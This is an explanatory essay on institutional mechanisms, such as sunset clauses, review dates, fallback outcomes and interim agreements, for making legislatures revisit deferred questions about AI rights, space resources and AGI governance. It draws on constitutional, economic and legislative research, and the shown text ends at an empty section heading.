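# Institutional mechanisms that force postponed AI decisions to be revisited

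## Why postponed AI decisions can be lost

Deferral means deliberately leaving a question for a later decision-maker. Drafters of constitutions, treaties and statutes often defer, usually because they cannot agree or expect their successors to know more. Several large questions about artificial intelligence (AI) seem well suited to deferral, including what legal rights AI systems should have and who should govern the most powerful ones. The risk is that nobody returns to a deferred question, and habit or events settle it in the meantime. Lawyers and diplomats guard against this with devices such as expiry dates, compulsory reviews and provisional treaties, most of which are much older than AI.

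### Three questions worth leaving open

The philosopher William MacAskill argues for deferring some decisions in *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. He thinks people currently lack the wisdom to know what rights to give AI systems or how to use the resources of space. More tentatively, he says the same about how to govern any national or multilateral project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful cognitive work.

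Possible answers on AI rights range from people owning AI systems outright, as they own software today, to AI systems owning themselves, earning wages, holding property and voting. If AI systems could vote, they would soon cast nearly all the votes, since they can multiply much faster than people can. MacAskill says he has no good answer, and mistakes in either direction look serious. He expects almost all future beings to be digital, so wrongly denying them rights would affect the great majority of future beings. But granting too many rights too early could make it harder for humans to keep control of AI.

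The stakes in space are high because its resources are so large. The sun emits about a billion times as much energy as reaches Earth, and a country or company that captured much of it could outgrow every rival without using force. Nobody has agreed on how to divide these resources or on whether future generations should have a share.

Whoever runs an AGI project decides whose instructions the AI follows. MacAskill argues that if AI then improved fast enough, the project could turn into something like a world government, and the rules its founders wrote for managing a research programme would apply to much else.

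### How a postponed choice lapses

A postponed question lapses by default when inertia or events settle it without anyone deciding it. Sometimes a provisional rule stays because nobody reopens it. For example, companies own their AI systems today, and that could become permanent without a vote in any legislature. MacAskill expects people who benefit from the arrangement to get used to it and resist change. He also expects AI companies to train their systems not to ask for rights, which would remove the most obvious source of complaints.

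Even an unpopular rule can become entrenched this way. *Deciding not to decide* (Ginsburg and Dixon, 2011) gives the example of the "notwithstanding clause" in Canada's 1982 Charter of Rights, which lets legislatures override some of the rights in it. The clause was extremely controversial at the time, but when the Liberal leader Paul Martin proposed in 2006 to prevent its use, he found little support among politicians or the public.

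Companies and states can also settle a question by acting before anyone has ruled on it. The United States is very permissive towards private extraction of space resources, and Forethought's essay describes "seizers keepers", in which whoever grabs the resources first holds them indefinitely, as a reasonably likely outcome. Iraq's oil is a smaller example. Its constitution left much of the sharing of oil revenue to the national parliament, which still had not passed an oil law when Ginsburg and Dixon wrote. Meanwhile, the Kurdish region claimed the authority to pass its own, so any later national law would have to accept or undo what the region had done.

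The difference matters for choosing a remedy. A set review date may be enough to bring a neglected provisional rule back before a legislature, but it does little about a company that is already mining, unless an interim rule forbids mining until then. An AGI project faces both risks. A temporary board could stay on because nothing has replaced it, or one company could build AGI while governments were still discussing a joint project.

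### Lock-in and the time available

A legislature can usually reverse a lapse with enough effort, but lock-in is extremely hard to reverse. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill uses a more exact definition from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. A feature of society locks in at a given time if there was notable uncertainty before then about how it would turn out in the long run, and significantly less afterwards. This definition makes lock-in a matter of degree. It also covers rulers who could change course but never will, which a definition based on impossibility would miss.

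AI could make lock-in easier. Until now, founders have died and their successors have reinterpreted or abandoned what they built. A government with AGI could instead train a system to enforce a particular constitution and give it authority over military and police machines. The government could store copies of the system in several places and periodically reload the original to check that the working versions had not drifted. Rulers could also start with temporary control and extend it, using ten years in power to secure another twenty, and those twenty to secure forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

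AI could also make lock-in possible sooner. AGI might set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up AI research so much that progress becomes extremely fast. Many of the technologies that make lock-in possible could then arrive within years or decades. MacAskill guesses that people may see widespread space settlement coming only a few years before it happens. A parliament that waited until the subject became pressing might have time for only one round of legislation.

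MacAskill argues that advanced technology could make today's arrangements last, even though almost nothing in history has. He attributes past upheaval to particular causes, such as mortality, new inventions and rival states, which advanced technology could remove. A period of unpredictable change could therefore still end in a stable state. His argument concerns technologies that nobody has yet built, and he says he is not confident this will happen. The case for revisiting devices does not depend on it, because drafters were losing postponed questions long before AI, and faster change would leave their successors less time to notice.

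### Why drafters defer anyway

Ginsburg and Dixon explain deferral partly by decision costs, which are the costs of deliberating, negotiating and finalising an agreement. Deferral reduces these costs because it is easier to agree that someone should deal with a question than to agree on the answer. For example, when the drafters of the US Constitution could not agree on the extent of federal courts' jurisdiction, they left it to Congress to decide whether to create lower federal courts.

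Deciding a contested question instead of postponing it can reduce support for the whole agreement, as may have happened with Kenya's new constitution in 2010. The first draft did not mention abortion. Members of parliament inserted a strict prohibition, the committee of experts loosened it, and churches then campaigned against the whole document. It passed with about 67% of the vote, but Ginsburg and Dixon think the result was arguably much closer than it would have been if the text had not mentioned abortion.

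Error costs come from the gap between what people expect a rule to do and what it does. In Taiwan in the 1990s, the opposition Democratic Progressive Party pushed for parliamentary checks on the president because it believed it had the advantage in parliamentary elections. After it won the presidency in 2000, those checks constrained its own president. Deferral lowers error costs because the later decision-maker knows more, and because an ordinary law is easier to correct than a constitution. South Africa's 1996 constitution commits the state to fairer access to land but leaves the means to legislation. The government later redirected its land grants from poor individual holders towards larger groups and black agricultural entrepreneurs without needing a constitutional amendment, though many supporters of land reform disliked the change.

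Decisions about AI rights are hard to reach, and the risk of error is high. People who disagree completely about whether an AI system can suffer might still agree that a legislature ought to address the matter, and a later decision could draw on evidence that nobody has now. But waiting reduces the risk of error only if the later body learns something and is still free to act on it.

### When the later decision never comes

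Ginsburg and Dixon measured how common deferral is using the Comparative Constitutions Project, a database of national constitutions since 1789. They chose 120 survey questions that record whether a constitution leaves a given issue to ordinary law. Of 981 constitutions, 579 (59%) left at least one issue to ordinary law. (Their frequency table implies 577, which is also 59%.) Constitutions deferred 2.29 issues on average, and El Salvador's 1944 constitution deferred the most, with 18. The average rose from 1.56 in constitutions that took effect before 1919 to 3.50 in those that took effect since the Second World War. Many of these issues are important, including the most common one, who qualifies for citizenship.

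Constitutions with more of these clauses also tended to last longer, after controls for wealth, democracy, ethnic division and other factors. This is some evidence that deferral does no general harm, but it is only a correlation. Countries stable enough to trust their future parliaments may have longer-lasting constitutions anyway.

The count also measures only postponement. Ginsburg and Dixon rely on individual cases to show what happened afterwards, and several of them went badly. Afghanistan's 1964 constitution allowed for new political parties, but the implementing law never passed. They connect that failure with the legislative gridlock that followed and with a coup nine years later. Brazil's 1988 constitution needed, by one observer's calculation, 314 new laws and 56 complementary acts, and a fragmented Congress could not keep up. Issues left to ordinary law were left "permanently undecided",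 or the executive, the courts or the state governments resolved them against the drafters' intention.

Dixon calls this kind of blockage "burdens of inertia" and has developed the idea since the 2011 article. In *The Core Case for Weak-Form Judicial Review* (2017), she argues that such burdens can delay even rights that a majority recognises. In *On Responsive Judging* (2024), she sorts them by cause. Priority-driven inertia arises when voters favour a change but do not care about it very much. Hickey (2024), in *Beware these Dworkinian Wolves (in 'Neo-Elyian' Clothing)*, explains that legislators have often just not found the time. The retirement ages for judges in many US state constitutions seem to be an example, since many people think they are too low but few legislatures will use political capital to raise them. Coalition-driven inertia arises when a party is split and its leaders prefer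 to keep the subject off the agenda. Compound inertia combines a failure by the executive to protect rights or other constitutional norms with a failure by the legislature to supervise the executive. Any of these could plausibly delay AI rights.

Dixon's remedy is for courts to push, through rulings that are broad in reach but leave the last word to others. She warns that legislators may stop trying if judges do the work for them, and that a court that misreads public opinion may provoke a backlash. Verdugo and López (2026), in *Constitucionalismo responsivo cuesta arriba*, are more doubtful still. Chileans broadly agreed for years that their pension system had serious problems, yet reform came only in 2025, and Verdugo and López think court rulings had merely deepened the conflict. They note that people who agree that a problem exists may still disagree about whether to drop the present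 policy or what should replace it. This seems right, and it limits what any revisiting device can do, since forcing a vote on AI rights would not produce a majority for a particular answer.

### What a revisiting device must supply

A device that guards against lapse has to supply a moment, a duty to act, a fallback outcome and a body able to decide.

A postponed decision can be revisited on a set date or after a specified event. Dates are simpler, but if AI progresses quickly, a date that seems prudent today could fall after the rush for space resources has begun.

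Some of the clauses that Ginsburg and Dixon studied require a legislature to act, while others only permit it to. Of 81 sampled provisions on voting qualifications, 58 required action. Even a duty to act may be too weak to matter. India's constitution obliges the state to "endeavour" to secure a uniform civil code, but when petitioners asked the Supreme Court to compel one, the Court left the matter to the legislature.

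The fallback outcome is what legally or practically happens if nobody decides by the deadline. Australia's founders wrote interim rules for federal elections, to apply until parliament replaced them. Parliament took 17 years to legislate on voting procedures, and the delay had no practical consequence. When the fallback is this acceptable, people have little reason to hurry. The choice of fallback also affects how each side bargains.

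Finally, a postponed decision can be lost if no one is able to make it. Brazil's Congress had the authority to pass the laws it was required to pass, but no party had won a majority there between 1988 and the time Ginsburg and Dixon were writing. The problem could be worse with AGI, because by the time of the review, the project might be more powerful than the body reviewing it.

Six devices supply one or more of these things, and drafters can combine them:

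- A sunset clause ends a law or power on a set date unless someone renews it; MacAskill would put a renewal requirement in every major new law or institution.
- A review clause creates a duty to examine a rule at a set time, but the rule survives if the review never happens.
- An event trigger starts a review or decision when a defined event occurs or a measurement crosses a threshold.
- An interim agreement binds its parties now and commits them to negotiate a permanent arrangement later, as the founders of the satellite network Intelsat did.
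- A reserved amendment procedure fixes in advance who may change an arrangement, when, and by what majority.
- A decision forum is a body with the members, mandate and resources to take the postponed decision.

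## What happens if nobody decides in time

Whether a legislature should postpone a decision depends partly on what happens if it never returns to the question. Leaving the legal status of AI systems open is reckless unless the interim rule would be tolerable as a permanent one, in which case it is fairly safe.

### When deferral beats deciding now

An expected-value calculation makes the role of the fallback clearer. Let N be the value of deciding now and L the value of deciding well later, with better information. With probability p, the later body really reopens the question and decides it well. Otherwise everyone gets the fallback outcome, which has value F. Waiting also has a cost, c, such as the investment lost while nobody knows what the rules will be. The expected value of deferral is then

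pL + (1 − p)F − c

Deferral beats deciding now when this is greater than N. If a good later decision is worth more than the fallback, rearranging gives

p > (N + c − F) / (L − F)

Suppose L is 100, N is 60, F is 20 and c is 5. The right-hand side is then 45/80, so deferral makes sense only if the chance of a real reopening is above about 56%. If the fallback is worth 50, the threshold drops to 15/50, or 30%. If it is worth more than 65, deferral is better even if nobody ever returns to the question. Someone might value a fallback of permanent ownership of AI systems that can suffer at −100, which would raise the threshold to about 83%.

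Nobody can reliably estimate these quantities for AI rights. But the inequality shows why two people who agree that later legislators will know more can still disagree about waiting if they have different views of the fallback. It also shows that p has to be the chance of a decision, and a committee meeting on schedule and publishing a report doesn't count as one.

A better fallback lowers the threshold, but it may also lower p, the chance of reopening, because people are more willing to live with the outcome. Suppose p is 70% with a fallback worth 20, so deferral is worth 71. Raising the fallback to 50 helps only if p stays above 52%. If p fell to 35%, deferral would be worth 62.5, which is still slightly better than deciding now but worse than deferring with the harsher fallback.

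### How a bad fallback helps whoever writes the proposal

Drafters could respond by deliberately making the fallback unpleasant. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) shows one drawback of doing so, using a model of local referendums like those on American school budgets. An agenda setter, such as a school superintendent, proposes a level of spending, and voters can only accept or reject it. If they reject it, spending goes to a level the law fixes in advance, which might be zero or last year's amount. Romer and Rosenthal assume that the agenda setter wants the largest budget voters will approve and knows how everyone will vote.

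Suppose spending can range from 0 to 100. The pivotal voter, whose vote decides the result, wants 50 and dislikes overspending and underspending equally. The agenda setter wants 90. If the fallback is 10, rejection would leave the voter with 40 too little, so she will accept up to 40 too much, and the agenda setter gets 90. If the fallback is 40, the most she will accept is 60, which is twice her ideal minus the fallback. If the fallback is 50, she will reject any increase.

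With either of the low fallbacks, the voter ends up exactly as far from 50 as she would have been if the proposal had failed, so the agenda setter gets the whole benefit of reaching a decision. The value of the later decision to the voter, L, falls to F, and deferral is worth only F − c even if the question is certain to come back.

Romer and Rosenthal also give the example of a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more expensive a replacement the voters will approve, even though the best size for the new bridge has nothing to do with the condition of the old one. Most voters can therefore be better off when the agency is allowed to raise some tax without asking them, because it can then no longer threaten them with having no service at all.

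A change in Oregon law later provided a test of the theory. Before 1987, many of the state's school districts had a fallback of zero or close to it. From 1987 to 1990, the fallback was at least the previous year's spending in cash terms. In *The twilight of the setter*, Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found that this "safety net" sharply limited districts' ability to win approval for relatively large budgets by using the fallback as a threat. Romer and Rosenthal had devised the theory themselves, but the test is a fairly good one because the same districts faced both fallbacks.

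The theory applies to expiry dates. In 1976 some members of the US Congress hoped to eliminate outdated federal programmes by making programmes seek new authority at least every five years, starting from a budget of zero. Romer and Rosenthal warned that the bill might instead strengthen agencies whose work most of Congress wanted to continue, since an agency can ask for more money when the alternative is closing it down. They thought this especially likely if the committees had more reviews than they could handle.

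The agenda setter's power depends on having the sole right to make proposals. If somebody else could propose 50, the pivotal voter would prefer it to 90. An international AGI project whose charter expired after five years would therefore need rules on who may draft the renewal. If the project would dissolve without a renewal, and only the host government could draft it, the other members might accept a much smaller say than they wanted. Allowing any member to propose a rival draft would help, and so would a milder fallback, such as letting the project continue its existing work but not train larger models.

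### When today's decision becomes tomorrow's fallback

Most laws stay in force until someone changes them, so whatever a legislature decides today becomes the fallback in its next negotiation. Dziuda and Loeper (2011) studied how this affects voting in *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo*. In their basic model, two players repeatedly choose between two policies, called left and right. Events keep shifting what each player wants, and the policy changes only if both vote to change it.

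In a recession, for example, conservatives and liberals may both want more public spending. But conservatives may still vote against it because they fear that liberals will block a return to lower spending when the economy recovers. The same could happen with AI. After a serious accident, both parties in a legislature might want strict licensing of AI developers for a year or two. The party that usually prefers light regulation might still refuse, expecting that it could never get the requirement repealed.

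In one numerical example, both players prefer right on average, one strongly and the other very slightly. Their real preferences conflict 34% of the time, but they vote against each other 77% of the time. This happens because the fallback matters only when they disagree, and whenever they disagree, the second player is the one who wants left. She therefore defends left as the fallback, despite slightly preferring right on average. Her opponent responds by defending right more stubbornly. This makes future disagreements more likely, so the fallback becomes more valuable and both players defend their preferred fallback even harder. If they are patient enough and their preferences differ enough, they almost always vote against each other, and policy stops responding to events.

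Requiring wider agreement makes this worse. Under simple majority rule in a single chamber, one middle voter can change the policy whenever she likes, so she has no reason to vote strategically. A supermajority rule gives a veto to people with more extreme views, who each have more reason to defend a favourable fallback. *Dynamic Pivotal Politics* (2018), by the same two economists, finds that the polarising effect also grows with the volatility of the policy environment. Rapid AI progress would presumably make that environment very volatile, so lasting AI rules that need broad consent could be hardest to change when they most need changing.

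Automatic expiry can break the cycle. If every policy reverts to the same fixed fallback at the end of each period, today's vote has no effect on the next negotiation, and both players in the model vote for what they currently want. Dziuda and Loeper show that a well-chosen fixed fallback makes the players better off in total than one that depends on their last decision. When conditions switch between recognisable states, such as boom and recession, the law may need a different fallback for each. An earlier version of the paper, Dziuda and Loeper (2010), describes cases where both players would rather let their opponent dictate policy than keep their own veto.

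This argument covers only expiry dates that apply automatically. If legislators bargain over whether each new law should expire, the side that prefers the current fallback has a reason to resist, and Dziuda and Loeper suspect that such bargaining would become just as partisan. Even if total welfare rises, some players may not gain.

In their model, a special voting rule meant to protect a policy can make that policy less likely to be adopted. In an example with three players, a simple majority can replace left with right, but only a unanimous vote can replace right with left. If the players voted on their current preferences, this rule would reduce the share of the time that left is in force from 69% to 55%. But the middle player refuses to adopt a policy that she could not later remove, so left is in force 99.96% of the time. For the same reason, a constitution that made AI rights easy to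 grant and nearly impossible to withdraw might lead to very few being granted.

*Mandatory versus Discretionary Spending* (Bowen, Chen and Eraslan, 2014) is more favourable to lasting rules. In their model, two parties repeatedly divide a fixed budget between a public good and payments to their own supporters. Programmes that continue until someone changes them lead to more spending on the public good than programmes that need renewal each period. They also make both parties better off in expectation when the parties are patient, they are not too far apart, and power changes hands often. Andrews (2014) explains the reasoning in an article for Stanford's business school. When the fallback is zero, opponents of a programme can hold out for zero. When the programme continues by default, anyone who wants to change it has to offer the other side something, and the cheapest offer is spending on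 things both sides value.

This only seems to contradict Romer and Rosenthal. In their model, a zero fallback leads to more spending because the pivotal voter wants a substantial school budget and is afraid of losing it. A party that does not mind zero has no such fear. A drafter therefore needs to know who would suffer from expiry before using it as a threat. AI companies, for example, may be quite content if a law regulating them expires and leaves no regulation.

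Bowen, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Efficiency of Flexible Budgetary Institutions*, combine the two lines of work. Their model lets both governments and preferences change, whereas preferences were stable in the 2014 model. If spending drops to zero unless the parties reach a new agreement, its level depends on which party is in power, which they call political risk. If spending continues by default, political risk may remain, or the parties may be stuck with an old level that no longer suits either, which they call gridlock.

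The proposed solution is to combine permanent and temporary rules. With two periods, the party in power can set the permanent part of a programme at a level that suits the second period, then add or subtract temporary spending for the first. Over longer periods, sunset clauses with well-chosen dates can achieve the same result. Under more uncertainty, the parties can agree on a rule that sets spending for each possible state of the economy, as when unemployment benefits last longer in a recession. No later government can then find a change that it prefers and the other party will accept.

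By analogy, a legislature could pass permanent basic safety duties for AI developers and add stricter measures that lapse after two years. Neither party would have to treat a temporary measure as a permanent defeat. But "efficient" in these models means only that no alternative would make one party better off without hurting the other. The party in power at the start still chooses among the efficient rules, and for an AGI project that could be an enormous advantage. Writing a rule for each possible state also requires the parties to describe the states in advance, which is much easier for unemployment than for AI consciousness.

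### The automatic cuts of 2011

The US Budget Control Act of 2011 was an attempt to force a decision with a deliberately bad fallback. Congress had to agree on $1.2 trillion of deficit reduction over ten years, or cuts of the same size would fall across domestic and defence spending, a process called sequestration. In *Dynamic Legislation*, Kysar (2019) describes how Congress missed its January 2012 deadline, then delayed the cuts from January to March 2013, when they took effect. By the time of a budget deal later that year, the cuts had become the status quo. The deal reduced the deficit by $23 billion, less than 2% of the original target.

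Two earlier laws had failed in a different way. The Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act of 1985 set annual deficit targets and threatened automatic cuts if Congress missed them. Congress used accounting tricks and moved the targets, then abandoned the scheme after a recession began in 1990 and the cuts looked too harsh. A 1990 replacement required Congress to pay for new spending or tax cuts. It expired in 2002 without causing any automatic cuts, partly because Congress had found ways around it. Congress once repealed a tax provision to pay for other tax breaks, then reinstated it shortly afterwards.

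Kysar concludes that such threats will always fail because nobody can set the penalty correctly in advance. Legislators put up with a penalty that is too mild and repeal or evade one that is too severe. "Always" seems too strong for a conclusion based on a handful of laws from a single legislature, and the absence of automatic cuts in the 1990s could partly mean that the threat was working. But her explanation fits 2011 well. A compromise would have hurt both parties politically, and the cuts were not bad enough to make them accept that.

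Congress could also cancel its own threat by passing an ordinary law. Harsh fallbacks generally have this weakness, because the legislators who are supposed to fear them can usually remove them, and are most likely to cooperate to do so when the fallback hurts them all. An outside body could hold a legislature to the penalty, but it would need the power to do real damage.

The 2011 cuts also don't fit the agenda-setter model very well. That model assumes the proposer can find something the pivotal voter prefers to the fallback. If enough legislators to block a deal prefer the cuts to any available compromise, no proposal can pass. A bad fallback helps only when there is a better outcome that everyone who must consent can accept.

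Kysar prefers laws that adjust themselves to outside conditions, which she calls dynamic legislation. US tax brackets, for example, have risen automatically with inflation since the 1980s. Under such a law, the fallback keeps changing without Congress having to act each time. Congress can still override the formula, as it repeatedly did with one meant to limit Medicare payments to doctors before repealing it in 2015.

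Self-adjustment can also take away the pressure to decide. Kysar imagines legislators who all want a top tax rate of 35%. They will probably act if the rate is stuck at 25%, but they may not bother if a formula has already raised it to 34%. She thinks such cases are rare, and a one-point error in a tax rate hardly matters. Losing that pressure would matter more if an AI law automatically gave AI systems some minor protections and legislators then felt they had dealt with the subject.

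She also accepts that dynamic legislation needs information at the start. When legislators know little about the future but want to keep control of policy, she expects them to use expiry dates or other prompts instead. Legislators are now in that position on AI rights, because there is no agreed measure of AI consciousness to put into a formula.

### The whaling moratorium

In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted by 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to set catch limits for commercial whaling at zero from the 1985–86 season. The Commission was to complete a comprehensive assessment of the effects on whale stocks by 1990 at the latest, and then consider setting other limits. But the zero limits had no end date, so commercial whaling would remain banned if the members did not agree on new limits.

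The Commission's founding treaty requires three-quarters of the votes cast to change a catch limit. This rule, which had made the moratorium hard to adopt, also made it hard to lift. Members who opposed whaling on principle needed only slightly more than a quarter of the votes to keep the ban, and they had little reason to compromise because the ban would continue if nothing was decided. In 1994 the Commission accepted a scientific method for calculating safe catches, but members never agreed on the inspection rules meant to accompany it, so the limits stayed at zero.

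The voting rule has mattered more at some times than at others. In 2006 a resolution declaring the moratorium no longer necessary passed by 33 votes to 32, far too few to lift it. In 2018 a Japanese proposal to allow some commercial whaling lost by 41 votes to 27, so the ban would have survived even under simple majority rule.

For someone who wants to protect whales, the fallback worked, and it held through decades of deadlock. It was less effective at bringing about the later decision seemingly promised in the 1982 text. The Commission had committed itself only to carrying out an assessment and considering other limits, and members who preferred to keep the limits at zero could do both without changing their votes.

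The ban also applied only to countries that accepted it. The treaty lets members exempt themselves from a new rule by objecting in time, and Norway, which had objected, resumed commercial whaling in 1993. Iceland left the Commission in 1992, rejoined ten years later with a reservation to the moratorium, and resumed commercial whaling in 2006. Japan left in 2019 and began commercial whaling in its own waters. An interim ban on mining in space or on training the most powerful AI systems could lose members in the same way. A single departure from the AI ban might matter far more than one from the whaling ban, because the first country to build AGI might gain the power to settle the question for everyone else.

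## Sunset clauses: rules that expire unless renewed

In September 1789 Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison that "the earth belongs always to the living generation", and that every constitution and every law should therefore expire after 19 years. He got the number from mortality tables, which suggested that about half of the adults alive at any time would be dead in a little under 19 years. Jefferson did not think the power to repeal laws was enough, because factions take over legislatures and bribery corrupts them, so a law can stay in force long after most people have stopped wanting it.

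*Temporary Legislation* (Gersen, 2007) recounts Madison's reply, which was mostly practical. He argued that generations overlap, so nobody can say when one ends and the next begins. He also argued that lobbying and factional fights over what should come next would make government unstable as each expiry date approached. Gersen thinks Madison was clearly right about generations but is less convinced about the instability.

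Madison accepted expiry dates in ordinary laws, and in the first Congress he won one for the Impost Act, a tax on imports. Elbridge Gerry pointed out that without it, the president or a single chamber could keep the tax in force by blocking its repeal. With an expiry date, the president and both chambers have to agree to keep the law.

### From enactment to renewal

A legislature first decides what will expire and when. American states usually allow four to twelve years, according to *Sunset Legislation in the States* (Baugus and Bose, 2015). Gersen argues that the length changes how people behave before the law expires. Opponents of a law that expires in three years have little reason to try to repeal it in the second year, while people treat a ten-year law as permanent until its expiry date gets close.

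Someone then has to collect evidence, and the Knee Regulatory Research Center's *There Goes the Sun* (2026) describes how Texas does this. A state agency evaluates itself, and the staff of a Sunset Advisory Commission separately analyze its performance, its costs and whether the state needs it. The commission holds public hearings and recommends that the legislature continue, reform or abolish the agency. If the legislature does nothing, the agency closes. The commission reviewed 13 bodies in 2024 and 2025.

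At the vote, legislators can renew the law or agency unchanged, renew it with changes, merge it into another or let it lapse. The US Congress often extends the law for a few weeks or months instead, which postpones the debate.

*Sunsets Are for Suckers* (Underhill and Ayres, 2022) uses the term "conditional sunset" for a clause under which a law expires unless an evaluation finds that it works. A favourable evaluation may only allow the legislature to renew the law, or it may keep the law in force automatically, so that the law survives if the legislature does nothing. *The Case for Contingent Regulatory Sunsets* (Manns, 2025) proposes periodic reviews of the actual costs and results of major federal regulations, since the original forecasts tend to be optimistic.

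A conditional sunset needs a definition of success that people accept before they know the result. Legislators could probably write one for a rule that makes AI developers report accidents, but not for a law on AI rights.

### What legislators learn between votes

Gersen's main argument for expiry dates is that a second vote can use information that nobody had at the first. The new information is most valuable when the first decision was probably wrong, and when people disagree about facts. It helps less when they want different things. An expiry date therefore suits a rule on testing AI models for dangerous abilities better than a rule on whether AI systems may vote, although the voting question depends partly on facts people might learn.

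Expiry dates may also protect legislators from panic. People tend to overestimate a risk after a vivid event such as a terrorist attack, and legislators often cannot wait for them to calm down. A temporary law lets legislators act without committing themselves for long.

Sunset clauses also give legislators leverage over lobbyists, who often know more than legislators do and have an incentive to hide whatever hurts their case. If lobbyists need another vote in three years, legislators can punish them for misleading claims. Gersen compares this with venture capital, where investors pay in stages so that they can stop if a company disappoints them. The comparison seems apt for AI, since developers know far more about their systems than any legislature does.

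*Lasting Legislation* (Kysar, 2011) disagrees with most of the case for sunset clauses. Legislators can amend a permanent law when they learn something new. For example, Congress wrote a ban on HIV-positive foreign visitors into immigration law in 1993 and removed it in 2008 because scientific opinion had changed. That took 15 years, though, so the example only weakly supports relying on repeal.

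Her point about the quality of the evidence is stronger. People hurry to use a temporary tax cut, which makes it look more effective than a permanent one would be. Companies facing a temporary environmental rule may put off expensive changes and wait for it to expire. An AI developer could do the same with a three-year rule on protecting its models from theft, and legislators would then be reviewing a rule that nobody had properly tried.

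Kysar also argues that people underreact to new risks as well as overreact to them. They tolerate dangers they are used to, and they mind an immediate burden more than a later one. Legislators took decades to regulate lead, asbestos and cigarettes. If the first law on a new risk is too weak, an expiry date could make things worse by removing even that limited protection.

Legislators also have to choose an expiry date. Ideally a law would expire when it began to do more harm than good, but they rarely know when that will be. With AI they would have to guess the pace of research too. They could measure the term in computation instead of years, but they would still have to choose a number.

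### Paying for the same law twice

Kysar's other main objection is that each expiry date gives legislators something to sell. Gersen's arithmetic helps show how much. Suppose a law is worth v a year to some industry, which values each year at δ times the year before. A permanent law is then worth v/(1 − δ), which is 10v if δ is 0.9. A law that certainly ends after five years is worth about 4.1v. If Congress instead has an 80% chance of renewing the law every five years, it is worth about 7.8v.

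The industry should therefore pay less at the start for the temporary law. But 7.8v is at stake again at each renewal, and improving the odds from 80% to 90% at one vote would be worth nearly 0.8v. Kysar thinks legislators can collect more in total this way, partly because campaign contribution limits stop them from collecting it all at once.

US tax law fits this quite well. Fewer than two dozen tax provisions were due to expire in the early 1990s, compared with more than a hundred by the following decade. Congress had been renewing a tax credit for research for nearly thirty years when President Obama proposed making it permanent in his 2011 budget. Senate Republicans asked for another extension instead, and Congress did not make the credit permanent until 2015. One member of Congress told a staffer that he would lose all his friends if tax breaks were permanent, because they would no longer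 have to visit every year. These are anecdotes, and budget rules gave Congress a separate reason to use expiry dates, because a tax cut that ends early appears cheaper.

Kysar and Gersen disagree less in their recommendations than in their arguments. Gersen wants legislators to prefer temporary laws when they respond to newly recognised risks. Kysar wants a general presumption against temporary laws, but a weaker one for emergencies and experiments. Early AI regulation is arguably an experiment, so it could have expiry dates even under Kysar's rule.

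### Whether an expiry date wins votes

Legislators often accept an expiry date to get a bill passed, because opponents know that a temporary law may do less damage than a permanent one and that they will have another chance to defeat it.

In *Sunsets and federal lawmaking*, Fagan and Bilgel (2015) tested this on the US Congress of 2007 to 2009. Underhill and Ayres report that about 31% of the 1,025 randomly sampled bills had some time limit, and that 13% of these became law, compared with 5% of the permanent bills. The raw difference does not show that the time limits helped, since Congress passes a good deal of routine temporary legislation, and sponsors may add a time limit because a bill is in trouble.

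To deal with this, Fagan and Bilgel needed something that affects whether a legislator includes a sunset clause but doesn't otherwise affect whether the bill passes. They used the legislator's number of children. They estimate an average effect of 60%, and about 20% for the bills that actually had sunset clauses. The second figure is presumably a proportional increase, since only 13% of those bills passed. The method works only if family size has no other effect on a bill's chances, which is doubtful. Parents may sponsor different kinds of bills, for instance. It is plausible that sunset clauses help bills pass, but the exact numbers are not very reliable.

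In a 2019 experiment, Underhill and Ayres recruited 1,639 American adults online and gave each one a description of a proposed law on either drug overdoses or Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The law had a liberal, conservative or neutral slant. It also had either no sunset clause, an ordinary one that would end the law after five years, or a conditional one that would do so unless the health department certified that the law worked. Because participants were randomly assigned to these 18 combinations, differences in support should come from the text rather than from the people reading it.

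Sunset clauses increased support for conservative laws but not for laws overall. The increase came mostly from liberals, and conservatives did not become more willing to accept liberal laws. Underhill and Ayres call this a "sucker" effect and suggest that widespread use of sunset clauses could gradually move the law in a conservative direction.

The result should be replicated before anyone bases a strategy on it. The difference was only marginally significant until Underhill and Ayres added more variables, the groups of liberals and conservatives were too small for reliable separate tests, and nobody in the sample was negotiating a real bill. Still, the experiment undermines the idea that an expiry date is a concession that appeals equally to both sides. Drafters who hope to win over opponents of AI regulation by offering an expiry date should first find out whether those opponents care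 about having one.

### What happens when states review their agencies

Colorado passed the first state sunset law in 1976, and about half the states soon followed. Baugus and Bose collected 505 reviews from 11 states, mostly from 2005 to 2014. Legislatures abolished the board or law under review in 104 cases, or 21%. Ohio accounts for most of these because it reviews many minor boards and temporary committees. Without Ohio, the share falls to about 11%. None of Alaska's 17 reviews or Connecticut's 12 led to abolition.

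A sunset clause can be useful even when it doesn't lead to abolition. In a small and unscientific sample of 15 reports, seven recommended or led to renewal with significant changes, while five led to renewal with no significant changes. Maryland, for example, closed its separate board for electrologists, who remove hair with electric current, and moved the work to a committee under the nursing board. This is encouraging for postponed AI decisions, where the aim is to make a legislature reconsider, even if it keeps most of what it has.

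The effect of sunset laws on public spending is unclear. A Nevada study estimated that sunset reviews saved Texas about $784 million over 27 years and cost $29 million. But Jonathan Waller's 2009 doctoral thesis found no statistically significant difference in spending between states with and without sunset laws. Baugus and Bose suggest that both findings could be true if wasteful states were more likely to adopt the laws and have since caught up with the others.

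Tanner Jones and Ryan Quandt make much larger claims in a 2025 study. The Cicero Institute's *New Research* describes it as a comparison of states from 1963 to 2022 that separates sunset rules for agencies from those for regulations. Quandt, who works at Cicero, reports in a summary for the Archbridge Institute that adopting a sunset law was associated with a 27% rise in income per person within ten years. Closing a few boards could not plausibly add a quarter to a state's economy. Quandt himself says that the estimate becomes meaningfully smaller without poorly matched states, and that a few states drive the largest effects. Gains also fade after about five years, which he attributes to the first reviews clearing out the obvious candidates and agencies then learning how to survive.

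Reviews also take time and money. Underhill and Ayres cite a 1990 survey that found 12 states had given them up. The reasons included the expense, heavy lobbying, little public participation and the small number of agencies that closed.

### Behaviour that outlasts the law

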